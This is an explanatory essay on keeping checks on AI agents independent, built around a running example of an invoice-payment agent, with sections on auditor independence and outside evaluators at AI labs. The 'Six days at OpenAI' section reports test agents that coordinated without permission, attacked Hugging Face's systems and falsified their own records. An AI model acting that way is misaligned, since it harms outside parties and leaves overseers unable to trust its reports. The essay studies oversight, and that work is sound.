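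Individual pairs varied far more than this, partly because some sets of claims were harder. Depending on the pair, both models accepted anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of the false claims. A pair therefore needs testing even when its models come from different vendors. These figures are limited because the models judged fixed claims rather than an agent's work, and because Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of written answers.

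Correlated checks are still worth having. In the same experiments, the second model disagreed with about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. If a second payment check performed as well, the company would have a chance to stop about two in five of the bad payments that its better check had let through, provided someone investigated the disagreements.

Much of the apparent conflict with Kohli's panel, which added nothing to its best member, comes from a difference in what the experiments compared. Ron and colleagues compared groups with the *average* program, which a vote easily beats because it cancels out an occasional bad member. Kohli compared the panel with its *best* member, whose good judgement a vote can dilute. Nogueira and colleagues made both comparisons. Voting improved on the average program, but their strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the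 best model alone reached 0.98.

A company that already has a good check should therefore be wary of letting weaker ones outvote it. Letting any one check hold a payment avoids this, though it causes more false alarms.

The evidence for using different models seems fairly consistent. Groups of different models usually share fewer errors than copies of one model, and usually perform at least a little better. But the size of the benefit ranges from substantial to almost nothing, and no experiment shows that choosing another vendor makes a check independent.

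### Long runs of work

Nearly all of these experiments concern a single answer or a short program. Checking a payment agent's work is harder, because the agent may take dozens of steps over several days, exchange emails with a supplier and rely on something it read at the start. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find faulty steps in agents' work. Their accuracy at locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Frontier models generally handled long runs better than small models did.

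If every judge gets worse on long runs, Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that two judges will share more misses than their average miss rates suggest, though how many more is an open question. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tests how well each of six frontier models finds failures in long runs. Those results would help a company choose one judge, but a company with two also needs to know which failures both miss.

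*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the runs it evaluates, so in general, rates measured on one agent can't safely be applied to another. The paper proposes a way to correct for this where possible and to audit a random sample of runs, but its planned test of how run length affects live AI judges has not yet been done.

No published experiment appears to have tested several of the newest frontier models on a large set of long agent runs with known faults and reported how often the models missed the same faults as each other and as the agent. There is even less evidence on systems in which AI does every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that nobody has directly measured shared failures when related models write software, defend it and test it. Evidence from pairs of programs and pairs of judges suggests that such failures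 would overlap, but it doesn't show by how much.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent and its judge may agree because both rely on the same stale source, such as an out-of-date supplier list. Even a thorough comparison of models would miss this source of shared error. The paper argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

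## Evidence and reviewers the agent does not influence

It is hard to give a check evidence that the agent did not use when the agent collects the paperwork. Suppose the company orders forty office chairs from an approved supplier, who never sends them but emails the payment agent an invoice and a forged delivery note. The agent files the note, matches it with the invoice and proposes the payment. The AI check and the clerk look at the same file and approve the payment. All three have relied on the same forged note. A quick call to the warehouse would have shown that the chairs never arrived.

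*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li et al.) proved that adding more readers of the same file wouldn't help. It gives citations as an everyday example. A reference to an invented paper looks the same on the page as a real one, and readers can tell them apart only by searching the literature. The paper cites an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

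### Where the evidence comes from

The agent's own report is the weakest evidence, since Lee and colleagues found that such reports often omit rules the agent broke. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. This works only if the agent can't write to the log. Separate software should keep the log and add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the one before. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match, and the company can detect the change as long as it stores the latest code where the agent can't reach it. Even then, an entry may have been false when it was recorded.

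Records that other people hold are better, though each of them answers only some questions.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily summary | The agent | What the agent reports having done | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong |
| Protected log | Separate software | Every instruction the agent sent | Whether the company owed the money |
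| List of payments | The bank | Where the money went, and how much | Whether the company owed the money |
| Count of deliveries | Warehouse staff | What arrived | Whether the price was right |
| Monthly statement | The supplier | Invoices the supplier considers unpaid | Fraud by that supplier |

The bank's list is strong evidence of where the money went, but not that it should have gone there, because the bank was only carrying out the agent's instructions.

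A reviewer also has to look at the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up individual lines of the companies' accounts. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. There were only 20 such cases, and the errors were simple, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong year. Still, when the reviewer missed more errors, it was because it had looked up fewer lines.

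On a long task, outside evidence has to arrive before mistakes build up. Li and colleagues suppose that each step is right with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were right. If the company wants a probability of at least τ that every step since the last check is right, the longest stretch it should allow between checks is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, this comes to ten steps between checks. An agent that spends forty steps on a disputed invoice would need several checks, plus one before it does anything irreversible. The company has to measure p for its own agent, because an optimistic guess would make the gaps too long.

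### What accountants already do

Accountants faced this problem with people long before AI. Under *segregation of duties*, no one person can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay for them. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

Companies usually check a supplier's bill with a *three-way match*. The purchasing department's order shows what the company agreed to buy, the warehouse's receipt shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the supplier wants to be paid. If the order is for 40 chairs at £90, the warehouse counts 36, and the supplier bills for 40 at £95, the company owes £3,240 rather than the £3,800 on the invoice.

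The match is valuable because three different parties produced the documents. The forged delivery note removes that value because two of the three documents now come from the supplier, though the agent still has three and no paperwork rule is broken. The company should therefore accept receipts only from the warehouse's own system. It should also confirm any change of bank details by calling a number it already had, never one in the message requesting the change.

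The agent can also influence an honest witness. If it emails the warehouse to ask "Can you confirm that 40 chairs arrived?", a busy employee may agree without checking. Some warehouses avoid this with a *blind count*, in which staff count a delivery without seeing how many items the company ordered.

Ruth Hallam's authorisation record already separates most of these duties. The agent can read orders and delivery notes but can't create them, and it can't edit supplier records. The risk arises when the warehouse falls behind and someone suggests letting the agent enter receipts too. Giving that job to a second agent would be safer, because neither agent could fabricate an entire purchase alone. But if both run on the same model and read the same emails, one convincing forgery could still get past both.

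### Confidence as a trigger

Many companies plan to call in a person only when the AI is unsure. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 gives this as an example of human oversight: a person intervenes when an output has a low confidence score. Shankar Siva objects in *Response to Consultation* (2026) that the system being overseen produces this score, so the arrangement fails when the system is confident and wrong.

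Suppose the payment agent refers every invoice that it scores below 90% to the clerk. Smudged scans get low scores, so she sees many of them. A good forgery looks like an ordinary invoice, so it scores 99% and is paid without her seeing it. Testing the scores against past invoices helps less than one might expect, because a forger is trying to produce an invoice that scores well.

Siva, a governance and risk adviser, proposes asking whether three things are independent of the AI: what triggers a person's attention, what information that person receives, and how they can interrupt the system. If any of them depends on the AI, the company should treat the arrangement as part of the system rather than oversight of it. Siva adds that many banks may rely on the same model. A fault in its confidence scores would then simultaneously weaken those banks' ability to notice trouble.

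Confidence scores are still useful for sending smudged scans to the clerk, as long as other triggers exist that the agent can't affect. One is a fixed rule, such as referring any payment to a recently added account. Another is random selection. If the company investigates 30 of each day's 600 payments at random, and eleven bad ones are getting through a day, it has about a 43% chance of picking at least one on any given day and a 94% chance over five days. The investigator still has to ring the supplier or the warehouse, since rereading the agent's file would probably lead to the agent's conclusion.

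### Six things an agent and its check can share

An agent and its check may share more than documents. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things they may have in common, which apply to the payment agent as follows.

| What they share | Example | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both learned from similar public text, so both see the same kind of fake invoice as normal | Ask the vendors what data they used |
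| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model | Compare their misses on planted faults |
| Training and vendor | One vendor taught both to favour the same style of explanation | Hide who wrote the work before the check judges it |
| Tools and context | Both read the same supplier list and the same scanned text | Audit how the company set them up |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns rather than fixed rules | List the faults that each fixed rule covers |
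| Standard checked against | Both enforce a written rule that is itself mistaken | Have the owner review the rule |

AI models can share training, a base model and public data to different degrees. Using a reviewer model from a different vendor usually changes the training and perhaps the base model, but not the public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

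Shared tools are probably the easiest problem to fix, but they are also easy to miss. If the company's scanning software misreads £1,580 as £7,580, two unrelated models will both receive the wrong figure. The company can give the checking model the original image instead of the software's output.

A standard shared by the agent and the check is the hardest problem to detect, because everything appears to work. Suppose the written rule is to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order. The agent follows the rule and the check confirms this, but the company pays for chairs that never arrived. Somebody could find the gap by comparing the rule with Hallam's one-line purpose in the agent register, which mentions "goods that arrived".

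### What rules and proofs can establish

Fixed rules restore independence only for the faults they cover. Some rules are simple enough to prove correct in every possible case, which is stronger than testing them in some cases.

For example, Hallam limits the agent to £300,000 a day. A small program sits between the agent and the bank and keeps a running total, T, which starts each day at zero. When the agent requests a payment of amount a, the program releases it only if

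T + a ≤ £300,000

and then adds a to T. The total starts below the limit, and no release can take it above the limit, so it never exceeds £300,000 whatever the agent does. Nobody needs to know anything about the agent to be sure of this.

The proof assumes that every payment passes through the program and that the program finishes one request before it starts the next. Suppose T is £285,000 and two helper agents each request £10,000 at the same time. If the program checks both requests before updating T, each appears to bring the total to £295,000, but the company pays out £305,000 in total.

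Engineers have proved that much larger programs meet their specifications. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof also depends on assumptions, in this case about the hardware, the start-up code and the software that translated the program into machine code.

Rules and proofs can't be used to check whether the specification is right. The spending program can't detect that £300,000 is far too much for a company that normally pays £80,000 a day. It also can't determine whether "goods that arrived" should include chairs that arrived broken, so Hallam has to decide that. As the company hands more of the routine checking to software, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in decisions like these.

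### How human reviewers lose their independence

People learn about invoices very differently from language models, so they seem an obvious source of independent judgement, but they miss a great deal even without an AI to mislead them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found only about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions.

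Reviewers who see an AI's suggestion may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of the images when the suggestion was correct, but on only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Sánchez cautions that evidence of this harm comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

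The same effect would weaken the clerk's check. Suppose the AI check misses 10 of every 100 bad payments, and the clerk on her own would miss 20% of those ten. Two would then get past both checks. If seeing the word "approved" raises her miss rate to 80%, eight would get past, even though the company still formally has two checks.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault its built-in tests didn't catch. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

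The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 65 cases they did more than run the built-in tests, but their tests produced evidence that exposed the fault in only 35, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without recognising the problem. When they failed to fix a fault, they still rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Hallam therefore can't rely on asking the clerk whether she checked properly.

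### Fatigue and fading skills

Approval fatigue adds to the problem as the number of requests grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% of the actions let 22% through, even though the software approved some dangerous ones without asking.

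Applying Turan's formula to the payment agent gives a similar result. The agent makes about 23 faults a day, 18 of them on the odd invoices, which number 60. Suppose the clerk stays perfectly reliable for 100 reviews. If she reviews all 600 invoices in random order, she catches about 36% of the faults and misses 15. If she reviews only the odd invoices, she catches all 18 of their faults and misses the five or so on the ordinary ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people, and real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

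The clerk's approvals may even make the agent harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, so the agent learns to write smoother summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. They present this as a risk, not an observed effect.

Over months, the reviewer's skill can fade too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures that doctors performed *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so lost skill is not the only possible explanation. AI does help while doctors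 are using it. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Gan and Gan also built a model showing why a sensible company might let its staff's skills decline. When the automated checker is very good, extra human skill prevents few errors, so paying for practice looks wasteful. In their numerical example, a company with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and a company with a weaker one catches 86.8%. When the checker first breaks down, the first company catches only 21.5% of errors and the second catches 75.0%.

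### Keeping a reviewer independent

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide first. The clerk reads the order, the receipt and the invoice, records her verdict, and only then sees the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research showing that such designs reduce over-reliance on AI, but some remains. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, people who had already given an answer still switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. Deciding first also takes longer, so the company could manage it for 60 invoices but not for 600. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

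AI can help reviewers if it directs them to the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for court judgments against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used the assistant, which cited its sources, were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. A note that the warehouse counted 36 chairs would be more useful to the clerk than a green tick.

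Planted faults can test the clerk as well as the software. If internal audit adds two bad invoices a day for twenty working days and she catches 30 of the 40, her true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. Audit must also stop any planted invoice she approves before it reaches the bank.

Planted faults may also keep a reviewer alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When a task without any fault came in between, participants fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a few planted faults every day would work better than a big test once a year.

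An easier check is to see how often the clerk's ordinary record shows her overruling the AI. If the AI is known to make mistakes and she never overrules it, she isn't really reviewing its work. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their score instead of their reviews. A clerk whose bonus depended on overruling the AI would have an incentive to do so even when it was right.

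People need regular practice without the AI to keep their skills, and the law already requires regular practice in some industries. According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The clerk could process a batch of invoices by hand every week, and audit could measure how many planted faults she finds. The company has to do this while the AI still works, because training that begins after a breakdown comes too late to help with that day's invoices.

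### Does independence require a human?

Because people are so easy to influence, a company might reasonably ask whether it needs human reviewers. Ghanem accepts that the case for *independent* checking is not automatically a case for *human* checking. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

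Ghanem therefore leaves people with three jobs: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for it, and being able to halt it when its internal checks may have failed. None of these requires anyone to approve individual payments. Ghanem presents the case for these jobs as design arguments that depend partly on current law, which a country could change.

Li and colleagues call human judgement an "ineliminable structural requirement", but they would still automate a great deal. Work that software can verify completely, such as reconciling settlements, may need almost no outside checks while it runs, once people have reviewed the specification and the software that enforces it. Under their proposal, only people and institutions would have the authority to set or change an agent's goal.

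Their mathematics does not establish even that limited role. The result about identical records shows that a check needs outside information, which a bank's computer or a warehouse scale could supply. A second theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever, but this doesn't show that a person could. The human role comes from their assumption that the AI serves human purposes and that authorised people or institutions decide its goal. This assumption is sensible and gives Hallam authority over the agent's purpose, but it doesn't make her or the clerk better at spotting a forged invoice.

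Experiments give further reason not to put a person in charge of every decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. In a medical trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

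These are averages over very different tasks, few of which involve catching an agent's mistakes. They also obscure some clear successes. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this exploratory finding doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

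For the payment agent, it would be sensible to have software match the routine invoices, the clerk investigate the odd ones by telephone, and Hallam decide what counts as a proper payment. Ghanem predicts that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of payments within firm limits will catch more errors than having someone approve every payment. Turan's simulation suggests the same, but the prediction still needs to be tested with real reviewers.

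## Independence of the people who check

An auditor can have excellent evidence and still find it hard to report what it shows. Suppose the auditor who checks a sample of the payment agent's work is in Ruth Hallam's department. He telephones suppliers, compares their answers with the bank's list, and concludes that about eleven bad payments are getting through each day. But Hallam decides his pay, her own bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared, and she reads his report before the board does. He may soften his wording or sample fewer payments next month without writing anything false.

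### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for checking systems and software, divides the independence of a checking team into three parts.

*Technical independence* means the checkers took no part in building the system. They work out for themselves what it should do and use their own tools where possible, so they don't inherit the builders' assumptions.

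*Managerial independence* means the checkers answer to a different organisation from the builders. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when, and can report their findings without the builders' approval.

*Financial independence* means that the builders don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an awkward inquiry by cutting off the money.

For software whose failure could endanger astronauts, NASA wants all three kinds of independence: a separate team, separate managers and a separate budget. It does this because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, one kind of independence is not enough. If the auditor's salary were moved out of Hallam's budget, for example, she could still limit what he sees.

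Five practical questions expose most of the weaknesses in an arrangement like hers.

| Question | Independence at stake | Answer for Hallam's auditor | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | Managerial | Hallam | The board |
| Who pays? | Financial | Hallam, from her own budget | The board, from a separate budget |
| Who grants access to evidence? | Technical and managerial | Owen Pryce, who helped set up the agent | Nobody, because the auditor has a standing right to the bank's and warehouse's records |
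| Who can edit the report? | Managerial | Hallam | Only the auditor, though Hallam can point out errors and add a reply |
| Who can dismiss the checker? | Managerial and financial | Hallam | Only the board |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company that used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both fees by disputing the accounts. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it.

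Andersen also lacked technical independence, because it had advised Enron on some of the partnerships whose accounts it later checked and had done internal audit work for the company.

The managerial failure involved Carl Bass, a member of an Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions. Bass objected to how Enron accounted for several deals. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron had no formal power over its auditor's staff, but the fees it paid gave it enough influence to have Bass removed.

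That autumn Enron lowered its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Nobody can tell how much of the bad auditing came from the fees and how much from poor judgement or Enron's deception. The American reform of 2002 treated the fees as a large part of the problem. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and setting its fee, although the audited company still pays that fee.

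### Boeing's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to examine every part of a new design, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act for the FAA while the company pays them. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under the system used for the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed them.

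Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made this software much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know by how much. They relied on Boeing's description of the system, so they had little technical independence even in decisions they made themselves.

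Boeing assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten, with a result the pilot judged catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that several of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing had known this, but it found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

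The FAA delegated checks to the manufacturer but kept the final decision, so Rosenbacke and colleagues simplify slightly when they write that the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. Delegation had also existed for decades while flying became much safer. It is useful because the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. The same is true of AI, perhaps to a greater degree. After the crashes, Congress left delegation in place but required the FAA to approve the people who act on the agency's behalf.

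### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without permission, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

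The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits of two days each. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited them back after they questioned how it had put together the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. The extra time helped, because until the third visit they had mistaken the name of one of the most important agents for the name of a project stage.

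OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. As a result, the report describes in detail what the agents did but doesn't assess how well OpenAI responded or explain why the company was slow to understand the early warning signs.

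OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise.

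METR took no fee, but it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth on the investigation. A company that supplies the computing can decide how much analysis its investigators can do, even if OpenAI was generous in this case.

They needed the computing to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The credits presumably paid for OpenAI's own models. If so, the AI analysts may have shared blind spots with the agents they were studying, which would weaken the investigation's technical independence even though the three people in charge had not helped build either.

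### METR's defence and its critics

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and collected further data at their request. They also disclose that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this affected judgement calls they made during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their main claims.

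Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The argument concerns a plan to place METR's staff inside Anthropic, but most of it also applies to the work at OpenAI. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. By contrast, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw.

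Gyges also writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Weak independence doesn't establish that motive, and companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have kept METR out. Without METR, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account of the July incident. METR's report is also fairly credible about the agents' behaviour, because much of what it describes is embarrassing for OpenAI.

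A company can influence an evaluator without threatening it, and this is the more serious objection. METR's staff know that they need another invitation, just as Andersen's partners knew they needed next year's fee. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the incentive remains. And because OpenAI chose the questions, the public could not learn from even an honest report whether the company had fixed the problem.

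### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may occur while a company uses a model internally, long before release. They also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't see these procedures if they test only the model. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

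In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

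The terms for independent evaluators differ considerably. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower access at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
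|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | A team that OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

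Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly unfortunate because Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. Transluce does have some useful protections. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce will publish the request and the refusal. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which has authority but is still part of OpenAI's wider organisation, will receive the unredacted report.

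Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). But only two of the four assessors appear able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and none can read its internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

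*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can publicly explain how this limits its conclusions. That is much better than silence, but an employee's most valuable information may be about records that no outsider can obtain.

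METR's work at OpenAI gives it more freedom within a narrow area. OpenAI has selected its largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for METR to study, and METR will then set its own priorities. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its research may be very useful to OpenAI, but OpenAI has a great deal of financial influence over Goodfire as both a customer and a possible buyer.

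Anthropic has written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also does business with it. In 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude. A separate evaluation team within Accenture could limit the conflict, but the arrangement would still resemble Andersen's with Enron, which paid it for both auditing and consulting.

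Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible assessors and voluntarily allowed them to do valuable work, but that its programme falls short of Altman's promise. Anthropic's terms are broader, but each company still decides how long its outsiders stay.

### What METR could and couldn't establish at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before the new arrangement began. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions,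 and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish that the models were aligned. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they worked from Anthropic's own account, they had few ways to discover anything the company had missed.

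A larger METR team then had much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but again used free computing. The work led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement is good evidence that METR could criticise its host.

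The public could not examine much of the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing such details might increase the risk METR was studying. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its interpretation. They could read all of October's findings, which rested on limited evidence, but they could see much less of the evidence behind November's.

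In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR investigator writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on private judgement in this way. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An accountant compares a company's figures with established rules, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and they could develop one more easily if they could see and criticise each other's evidence.

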